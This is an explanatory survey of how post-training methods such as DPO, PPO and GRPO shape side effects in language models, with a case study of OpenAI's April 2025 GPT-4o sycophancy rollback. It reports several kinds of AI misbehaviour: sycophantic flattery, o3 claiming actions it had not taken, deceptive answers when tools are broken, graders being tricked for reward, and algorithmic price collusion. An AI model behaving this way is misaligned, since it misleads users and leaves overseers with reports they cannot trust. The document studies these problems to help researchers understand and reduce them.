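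This was a reading of the model's internal states on prepared prompts, and the base model did not play any games. The prompts also listed "Cooperate" before "Defect". When asked to answer without reasoning first, three larger post-trained models cooperated 100% of the time if the options had those names, but only 36–52% of the time when they were called "Circle" and "Square". The apparent disposition to cooperate may therefore partly be a response to a word with good associations, and a base model could have learned those associations from ordinary text.

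### One decision and two hundred

Single-decision and repeated-play tests can give opposite results. When Liu, Du and colleagues asked for one choice with no history, the preference- or reward-trained checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than the SFT checkpoints in the public goods game. Over 200 rounds with a long history, they contributed 0.8 points less often. The difference also reversed in a game about restraint in using a shared resource (from +3.5 to −7.1) and in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone (from +2.7 to −7.3). The reversal is only a tendency, because the Volunteer's Dilemma was the only game in which all seven lineages shifted in the same direction.

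Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar divide when they used models to predict people's choices. In games with several rounds, base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons, but post-trained models usually predicted better in one-shot games. Predicting how people play is different from playing, but both results suggest that a one-question test of cooperation is a poor guide to what happens once players react to each other.

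### A later stage that raised cooperation

Later training can also restore cooperation. Liu, Du and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade lineage through seven checkpoints: the Qwen3 8B base model and six that NVIDIA released from successive stages of its post-training. With 40 rounds visible, average cooperation fell from 54% in the base model to 46% after SFT and 39% after RLHF. It then rose to 56% after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses. After three more stages, on mathematics, programming and software repair, it was 54%.

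The instruction-following stage appears to have had a large effect on cooperation, even though its reward had nothing to do with games. When given a history of 40 rounds, the final model cooperated as often as the base model, but its cooperation still fell more as the history grew, by 10 points compared with 6 for the base model. These results come from one model lineage, and nobody has trained a second copy without the instruction-following stage.

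### Why the results cannot rank the algorithms

The history table does not support a direct comparison of DPO, RLHF and GRPO, because each lineage has its own base model, demonstrations, preference data and settings, and GRPO appears only once, in a model trained for mathematics. The results also vary as much within each method as between methods. After DPO, the effect of a longer history became 4.6 points weaker in OLMo 3 and 6.9 points stronger in Tülu 3. After RLHF, it became 0.5 points stronger in InternLM2 and 8.8 points stronger in Nemotron-Cascade. DPO also raised public goods contributions from 56% to 91% in Zephyr but lowered them from 38% to 27% in Tülu 3.

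A controlled comparison of the algorithms should also vary the SFT data, because most of the change appeared at that stage.

### When less cooperation is better

Lower cooperation is clearly worse for the group in the public goods game, where every contribution adds to the total, but not always in other games. Suppose three players in the Volunteer's Dilemma each gain 4 points if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3.5. At that ratio of loss to gain, base models volunteered 70% of the time and SFT models 42%. Three players volunteering independently would average about 1.4 points each at the 70% rate and 1.75 at the 42% rate, because volunteers after the first lose points without adding to anyone's gain. In the Traveler's Dilemma, post-trained models made higher claims, which are more cooperative.

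*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that people in public goods experiments typically start out fairly cooperative and contribute less as the game goes on, so this decline isn't peculiar to post-trained models either. Withdrawing can be sensible, since a lone contributor in the three-player game earns 0.6 while each of the others earns 1.6. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on game payoffs with Advantage Alignment were useful partners because they defected against defectors. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, describes the language models that did well in a tournament against 240 classical strategies as nice, provocable and generous, meaning they tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive it.

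An average cooperation rate can't distinguish such a player from one that cooperates at random. Affonso measured responses to cooperation and to defection separately. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% and 0.3% of the time, which leaves almost no chance of restoring cooperation after a single mistake. Models also differed in the tenth round when they knew it was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated in most rounds up to the ninth.

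Defection is harder to justify as self-defence when all the players are copies of one model. If the copies stop contributing, each loses 0.8 points per round because of the model's own choices. But results from play against copies can overstate or understate how well a model cooperates with others. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked for answers without reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with themselves and with each other, but pairing any of them with the smaller Llama 3 8B produced almost complete mutual defection. Both patterns were weaker when the models reasoned step by step first. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that contributions also depended on whether models were told they were playing "another AI agent" or themselves, with differences of up to 4 points out of 10. In their first experiment, most models gave less to a supposed copy when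 the prompt asked them to put the common good first, and more when it asked them to be selfish. With reworded prompts and no request for reasoning, the differences were smaller and the pattern changed.

Cooperation between AI agents can also harm people outside the game. Two sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and Affonso cites experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to do this without being told to collude. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, so an evaluation that counted all cooperation as good would give them the top score for colluding.

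## How developers weigh side effects against capability, cost and stability

Developers who publish their reasons for choosing a post-training method mostly discuss computing power, benchmark scores and stable training runs. They also work on honesty and safety, but usually through training data or later tests, and they seldom cite either as a reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

### What each method costs to run

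PPO's four networks take up a lot of memory. In a common set-up, a frozen network needs about 2 bytes per parameter and a network in training about 16, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight. If every network has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
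| GRPO with a reward model | Model | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a program as judge | Model | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO | Model | Reference model | 144 GB |

PPO and GRPO need extra computing time because they must generate each response one token at a time before training on it. DPO trains on finished responses, whose tokens a network can process all at once. GRPO saves memory, but its generation time partly offsets that benefit, since it needs a group of responses to every question and reasoning models write long ones.

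*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports compute figures for the largest InstructGPT models. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second) and PPO took 60, about twelve times as much. These figures exclude the cost of human labels, which DPO also needs.

DPO is also simpler to run. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) explains that it avoids parts of reinforcement learning such as estimating advantages and clipping updates, so developers have fewer settings to get wrong.

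*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports its training time in unusual detail. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including nine days of post-training. The team tried several learning rates for DPO, using 64 GPUs per run. This took about 18 hours, spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That used about 113,000 GPU hours, which cost about $226,000 at the $2 an hour the team assumes.

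### The reasons developers give

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as "do not use commas".

Meta then changed DPO to make it more stable. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because including them could make the model repeat the ends of its answers or stop abruptly. Meta suggests this happens because the tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss raises and lowers their probability at once. Meta also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. It ran six rounds of post-training, collected new preferences in each, and used mainly the latest ones for DPO, so the pairs stayed closer to what the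 current model would write.

These changes address displacement and a stale dataset, two of the weaknesses that theory predicts for DPO. Razin and colleagues found that displacement can undo safety training, but Meta said it made the changes to improve stability, formatting and the match between the data and the model.

Meta addressed honesty in Llama 3 through its training data. It took passages from the pretraining text and had the model write a factual question about each one, answer it several times, and check the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta used these examples to teach the model to decline questions it couldn't answer. The same examples could be used with other training algorithms.

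In April 2025, Meta changed the order for Llama 4 to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta gave another capability reason in its announcement, saying that SFT and DPO could restrict exploration during reinforcement learning and so lower accuracy in reasoning, programming and mathematics.

Olmo 3 kept Tülu 3's order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues justify this order on capability grounds. They saw gains at each stage, and reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. The table shows some of the scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

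| Checkpoint | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 66.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| After DPO | 70.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| Olmo 3, after reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1, after 21 more days | 78.1 | 93.8 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

The longest run of reinforcement learning brought by far the largest gain in safety, almost 15 points. Yet Ettinger and colleagues credit the extra training with improving mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and describe most other scores as largely unchanged apart from the drop on AlpacaEval. They don't include safety among their reasons for extending the run. Their main results for the Think models include no test of sycophancy, calibration or cooperation.

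Developers shape a behaviour during post-training when they regard it as part of the product. The Olmo 3 team, for example, adjusted the DPO data for its Instruct model to encourage concise answers.

*DeepSeekMath* likewise presented GRPO as a way to improve mathematical reasoning with less memory than PPO. The distillation used in 2026 for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 could pass on a specialist model's other behaviours along with its skills, so testing each specialist only on its own subject would not be enough.

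### Which algorithm performs best

The case for DPO on performance has changed with each round of comparisons. In the original DPO paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%, as judged by GPT-4. *Large Language Models* notes that the models in that paper had at most 6 billion parameters.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion with models of up to 34 billion parameters. They also tested a version of DPO that repeatedly trains on newly generated responses. The helpfulness scores below are relative to another published model, and the programming tests used Code Llama 34B.

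| Test | SFT | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The margin was smaller in general dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. The paper's claim that PPO can surpass the other methods "in all cases" is too strong, since repeated DPO gave safe answers slightly more often and PPO did not improve on SFT with the smallest Code Llama.

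PPO won only after careful tuning. With a batch of 64 responses, it solved 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the model in training raised it to 44.4%. The last change also weakens the KL penalty, because a model that drifts slowly is no longer fully penalised for leaving its starting point. Developers who want the penalty to limit side effects may not want this change.

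DPO's results depended more on its training data. Its first version gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, with a helpfulness score of +2.46. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to the 95.8% in the table but cut helpfulness to −2.86, so DPO's poor helpfulness score came partly from the choice of which pairs to keep. Starting from the same safer model, PPO did better on both measures, with 99.6% safe answers and a helpfulness score of +4.47.

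In 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on models that reason before answering. The table shows each model's average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of chat, writing and knowledge, and its score on IFEval, which the average excludes.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.2 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 56.4 |
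| SFT, then DPO | 36.3 | 45.1 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 39.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 | 50.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 42.1 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 46.8 |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that GRPO is usually 1–3 points better than PPO and about 5 points better than DPO. On IFEval, however, DPO did best in both models, followed by PPO and then GRPO. They attribute this to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a response followed a specific instruction. If they are right, the algorithms that raised the average most may also have done the most harm to behaviour that the reward model scores inaccurately.

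The team also checked the GRPO-trained Llama model for side effects. Compared with the SFT model, the share of responses ending with an offer meant to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share praising the model's own answer rose by 22 points. Versions trained without reasoning showed smaller increases of 18 and 11 points. The team did not report these measurements for DPO or PPO, so developers can't tell from the comparison whether GRPO's higher scores come with more of this behaviour.

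### The alignment tax and its reverse

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through alignment training. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, the model's scores fell on some public language tests. Mixing pretraining updates into the preference training reduced these losses without reducing labellers' preference for the model's responses.

The tax also appeared with DPO. The 2024 Interconnects article *How RLHF works, part 2* quotes Qwen's developers as noting that DPO improved human ratings but worsened benchmark scores. According to the article, the data were probably mostly responsible. The tax isn't inevitable, since Bhaskar and colleagues found that training on chat alone made their Llama model slightly better at mathematics.

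Training for human preference can also make a model less honest, such as more sycophantic or overconfident, while its capability scores rise. A developer who tracks only capability won't see this. In Yao and colleagues' results for OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, the models' confidence grew sharply while their accuracy barely changed, which suggests such a loss of honesty.

Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, treat lost calibration as part of the alignment tax and try to recover it by merging models. They take the weights from before and after alignment and average them:

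$$\theta_m=(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+m\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the aligned model in the mixture, so the result is the earlier model at $m=0$ and the aligned model at $m=1$. Mixing requires no further training, so a developer can build several mixtures with little compute and test each one.

Merging could reduce overconfidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose the earlier model answers 70% of questions correctly and is 70% confident, while the aligned model answers 75% correctly and is 95% confident. If the mixture at $m=0.5$ has log odds halfway between the two, it will be about 87% confident. At $m=0.25$, it will be about 80% confident. If accuracy stays at 75%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 12 and then to 5. In a real network, averaging weights doesn't average the log odds exactly, and accuracy can move in either direction,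 so the developer has to measure both confidence and accuracy.

Hu and colleagues found merged models that were more accurate than both parent models and recovered much of the lost calibration, so developers of those models did not have to choose between accuracy and calibration. This does not show that merging would also reduce sycophancy, since a well-calibrated model can still be sycophantic. Moving back towards the earlier model could also weaken refusals learned during alignment.

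Other studies of merging have found both benefits and risks. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merged safety alignment into Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance. The models became much safer, with little or no loss on tests of their subjects. But *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested three merging methods on sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging for alignment can make a model's text degenerate, which a multiple-choice test of accuracy and calibration could miss.

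Merging is already part of ordinary development. Meta averaged Llama 3 models from runs with different data or settings at every stage, and the Olmo team merged checkpoints after SFT. Adding calibration to the tests developers use to choose a merge would be a small change.

### Other ways to limit side effects

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest option, but it limits wanted and unwanted changes alike. In the earlier worked example, a large β nearly stopped agreement with a false belief from rising, but it would equally limit a shift towards a clearer explanation with the same reward advantage. According to Interconnects, a model can also change substantially despite the penalty, because it has enough parameters to do so while staying close to the reference model on the data where training measures the distance.

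Mixing training data can preserve several abilities at once, with some loss in each. Bhaskar and colleagues used GRPO to train their reasoning Llama model on chat prompts, mathematics prompts or equal amounts of both, with the same number of steps in each case.

| Training data | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval (chat) | WildBench (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
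| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixture kept most of the gains in mathematics and on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. A developer could mix in examples of honest disagreement in the same way, but they won't necessarily overcome a reward that favours the opposite. Williams and colleagues found that their model still learned to manipulate some users even when most of its training data came from ordinary safety datasets.

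Separate reward terms address that problem more directly because the developer can reward honesty explicitly. Llama 2's safety training, for example, used two reward models. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for honesty, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the total is helpfulness plus $w$ times honesty, the more honest response gets the higher total only when $w$ is above 0.5. With a single overall preference label, the raters make that trade-off, and nobody can see or adjust the weight they gave to honesty. Separate reward terms still depend on an honesty score that the model can't easily exploit.

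Developers can also choose among finished checkpoints, which requires no change to training. In the Olmo 3 results, a developer who cared most about AlpacaEval would pick the DPO checkpoint, while one who cared most about safety would pick Olmo 3.1. The choice depends on which scores the developer looks at, and it can't avoid a flaw that every checkpoint shares.

### Choosing by engineering criteria

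Developers have good reason to choose the algorithm on cost, stability and capability, then test the resulting model. Experiments so far don't reliably show which algorithm makes a model more honest or cooperative, so a developer who pays more for PPO in the hope of a more honest model might not get one. A cheap, stable method also leaves time to find a problem, change the data and train again. Meta's six rounds of post-training for Llama 3 would have been harder to afford with a more expensive algorithm.

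This approach protects only the behaviours that someone tests. Olmo 3's developers chose DPO data that improved reasoning but, as Blank and colleagues later found, also made the 7-billion-parameter model more sycophantic. The data included both pairs written by the two Qwen models and pairs judged by a GPT model. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the Qwen pairs alone. The developers therefore had a less sycophantic option in their own dataset, but they needed to test for sycophancy to identify it.

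Developers who pick training runs by benchmark score may leave untested behaviours to chance, or even select for bad ones. If sycophancy is unrelated to benchmark scores, picking the best of ten runs is no better or worse for sycophancy than picking one at random. But if the judges behind a chat benchmark like agreeable answers, picking the highest score will tend to select a more sycophantic model. Preference-trained models similarly won automatic chat comparisons by writing longer answers, until AlpacaEval and WildBench added corrections for length.

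Testing also takes computing power, so no developer can test everything. Evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget while the Olmo team was developing its recipe on 7-billion-parameter models, and some scores varied by more than a point between repeated runs. But a short multiple-choice test of sycophancy, like the one Blank and colleagues used, takes little computing power compared with a benchmark where each answer can run to 32,000 tokens. Developers can reasonably decide not to train every model with both PPO and DPO to save money, but they have little reason to skip a test of whether the finished model abandons correct answers.

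## What went wrong in a released system: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

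OpenAI published two explanations. A short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison had found the first post thin, but he compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

### What changed in training

For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them. It trained the model with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measured whether responses were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update changed the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of the data, among other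 things. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI was more certain about some parts of this account than others:

| Part of the account | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy | "We believe" |
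| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Each change contributed once combined with the others | "May have", as an early assessment |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

In its earlier, shorter post, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, but in the later post it called them an addition. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in training in some other way, but it did not explain.

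### Why OpenAI released it

The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, in which a model answers fixed sets of prompts. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

A small group of users then tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

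OpenAI said some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before the release, and OpenAI's post understates how much warning the company had.

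OpenAI trusted the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as part of the training reward and as one of its A/B test measures. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would therefore look like an improvement. The test may also have made the problem worse, because picking the candidate users like best tends to select a more flattering one.

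### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

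The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and programming.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to quantify and A/B results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details of the new method.

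### How well reward tilt explains it

The reward-tilt theory, in which behaviour after training depends on the reward, the prompt and the reference model, fits much of this account. The thumbs signal changed the reward, memory added facts about the user to the prompt, and fresher data could have changed the reference model. The people who gave the ratings had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophantic rewards.

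The theory can also explain how changes that looked harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 higher for correcting a false belief than for agreeing with it, a tilt of −0.5. Three changes each move the tilt 0.2 towards agreement. As in the earlier example, the reference model agrees 20% of the time and β is 0.5.

| Changes included | Reward tilt | Agreement after training |
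|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 8% |
| One | −0.3 | 12% |
| Two | −0.1 | 17% |
| All three | +0.1 | 23% |

Training still makes the model less sycophantic than before if only one of the changes is made, but more sycophantic if all three are. A developer who tested each change alone, and checked only whether agreement stayed below 20%, would approve all of them. The numbers are invented, but they match OpenAI's belief that the changes made the model more sycophantic by weakening a signal that had worked against sycophancy.

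OpenAI has not published the measurements that would confirm this, such as the reward scores for responses that agreed with users and responses that corrected them. The theory's statistic for raters' bias uses comparisons between two responses, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applies to only one. The new signal also cannot explain why the March version was already sycophantic, unless OpenAI had been using the ratings in some other form.

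The rollback shows that the update as a whole changed the model's behaviour, but not which part of it was responsible. Testing the thumbs signal would require training a copy without it and keeping everything else the same. OpenAI has not reported doing this, and outsiders cannot do it because they lack the model, the ratings and the other rewards. Shapira and colleagues describe the public evidence on preference training and sycophancy as mostly observational, and often insufficient to separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. The GPT-4o case has the same weakness. OpenAI did not name its reinforcement learning algorithm or list a new one among the changes. The case therefore supports the view that rewards matter, but does not show whether DPO or another algorithm would have done better with the same ratings.

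### Sycophancy tests after the rollback

OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy and training against it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

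The A/B figures matter more than the offline scores, because they come from real conversations and measure sycophancy instead of users' approval. Both measures still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. If the company used similar graders for training and testing, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy those graders detect.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. The announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's user forum, said internal tests had found "no rise in sycophancy". OpenAI had apparently checked for sycophancy before changing the model's personality, which it had failed to do in April. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included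 raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

It is unclear whether a bad sycophancy score would now stop a release, because OpenAI has not published a threshold. Later system cards for ChatGPT's default models concentrate on related harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, but its safety results include no sycophancy score. Emotional reliance is a different problem from sycophancy, because a model can discourage dependence and still give in to a user who is wrong about a fact.

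One of these later releases suggests that a worse result on a behavioural test does not automatically block a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 update, reports that the share of acceptable responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This was a better reason than the one in April 2025, because the online experiments tested for the harm itself. But as in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results from live users more weight than a warning, this time from an offline test.

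According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced stricter alignment tests that can block even internal use of the model. It added them after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and because of Astra's hacking ability, so they are not evidence that models must now pass a sycophancy test before release.

Independent researchers have measured sycophancy in deployed models, but with different questions, so their rates can't be compared with OpenAI's scores. Two months before the April update, the Stanford benchmark SycEval reported a rate of 58% across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on mathematical and medical questions, counting changes from wrong answers to right ones. Later in 2025, the BrokenMath benchmark tested models on plausible but false mathematical claims, and the best model, GPT-5, answered sycophantically 29% of the time. In 2026,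 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that features that adapt an assistant to one user can make it more sycophantic, which supports OpenAI's tentative remark about memory.

### Other behaviours that OpenAI traced to training

OpenAI's clearest account of how a reward changed a released model is about a mostly harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

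The investigators found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The investigators then compared outputs the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison measures reward tilt directly, and the GPT-4o account includes no such measurement.

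The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread and later training reinforced it, because the company reused some of the model's outputs as SFT examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with these words. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but has not reported an experiment that separates the two effects.

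GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its programming tool. Turning off a faulty reward may therefore not be enough if its effects have already entered the data for the next model.

In a more serious case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. OpenAI's general explanation in the GPT-5 system card is that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward, but the company does not show that this happened with o3. For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI created partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them.

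| Test | o3 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Correctly declined to answer, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. The first three tests also closely resemble the situations OpenAI built for training. On AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable and badly specified questions, the gain was much smaller, and the newer model still failed to decline almost half the time.

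## Who should choose

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its staff chose the reward signals, and its users supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that probably made the model more flattering. So the question of who should choose a post-training method covers at least four decisions: what behaviour to aim for, whose feedback counts, how to combine conflicting feedback, and which algorithm to use. The last two overlap because some algorithms also determine how conflicting feedback is combined. Most people would happily let engineers choose the algorithm, but engineers have no special authority over how to combine conflicting feedback.

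### When the algorithm is also a voting rule

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. From best to worst, 60% of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair. The table shows the share of people who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| Response | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
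|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The total is the response's Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival it beats on each ballot. B has the highest count, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

A reward model trained on these comparisons also puts B first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single Bradley-Terry reward, fitted to comparisons from people who disagree, always ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. The reason is that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

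$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}P(i\text{ beats }j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and the right-hand side is its Borda count. A response with a higher score has a higher total on the left, so it also has a higher Borda count. In the example, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time.

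*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) extends the result to the trained model. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda count. With a penalty, it only shifts probability towards that response. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability and β is 0.5, ideal training produces B 63% of the time, A 34% and C 3%. DPO has the same ideal solution, so switching between PPO and DPO does not change the voting rule.

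Switching to Nash learning from human feedback does. This method drops the single score and treats training as a game between two models:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\,\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_1,\,y_2\sim\pi_2}\big[P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)\big]$$

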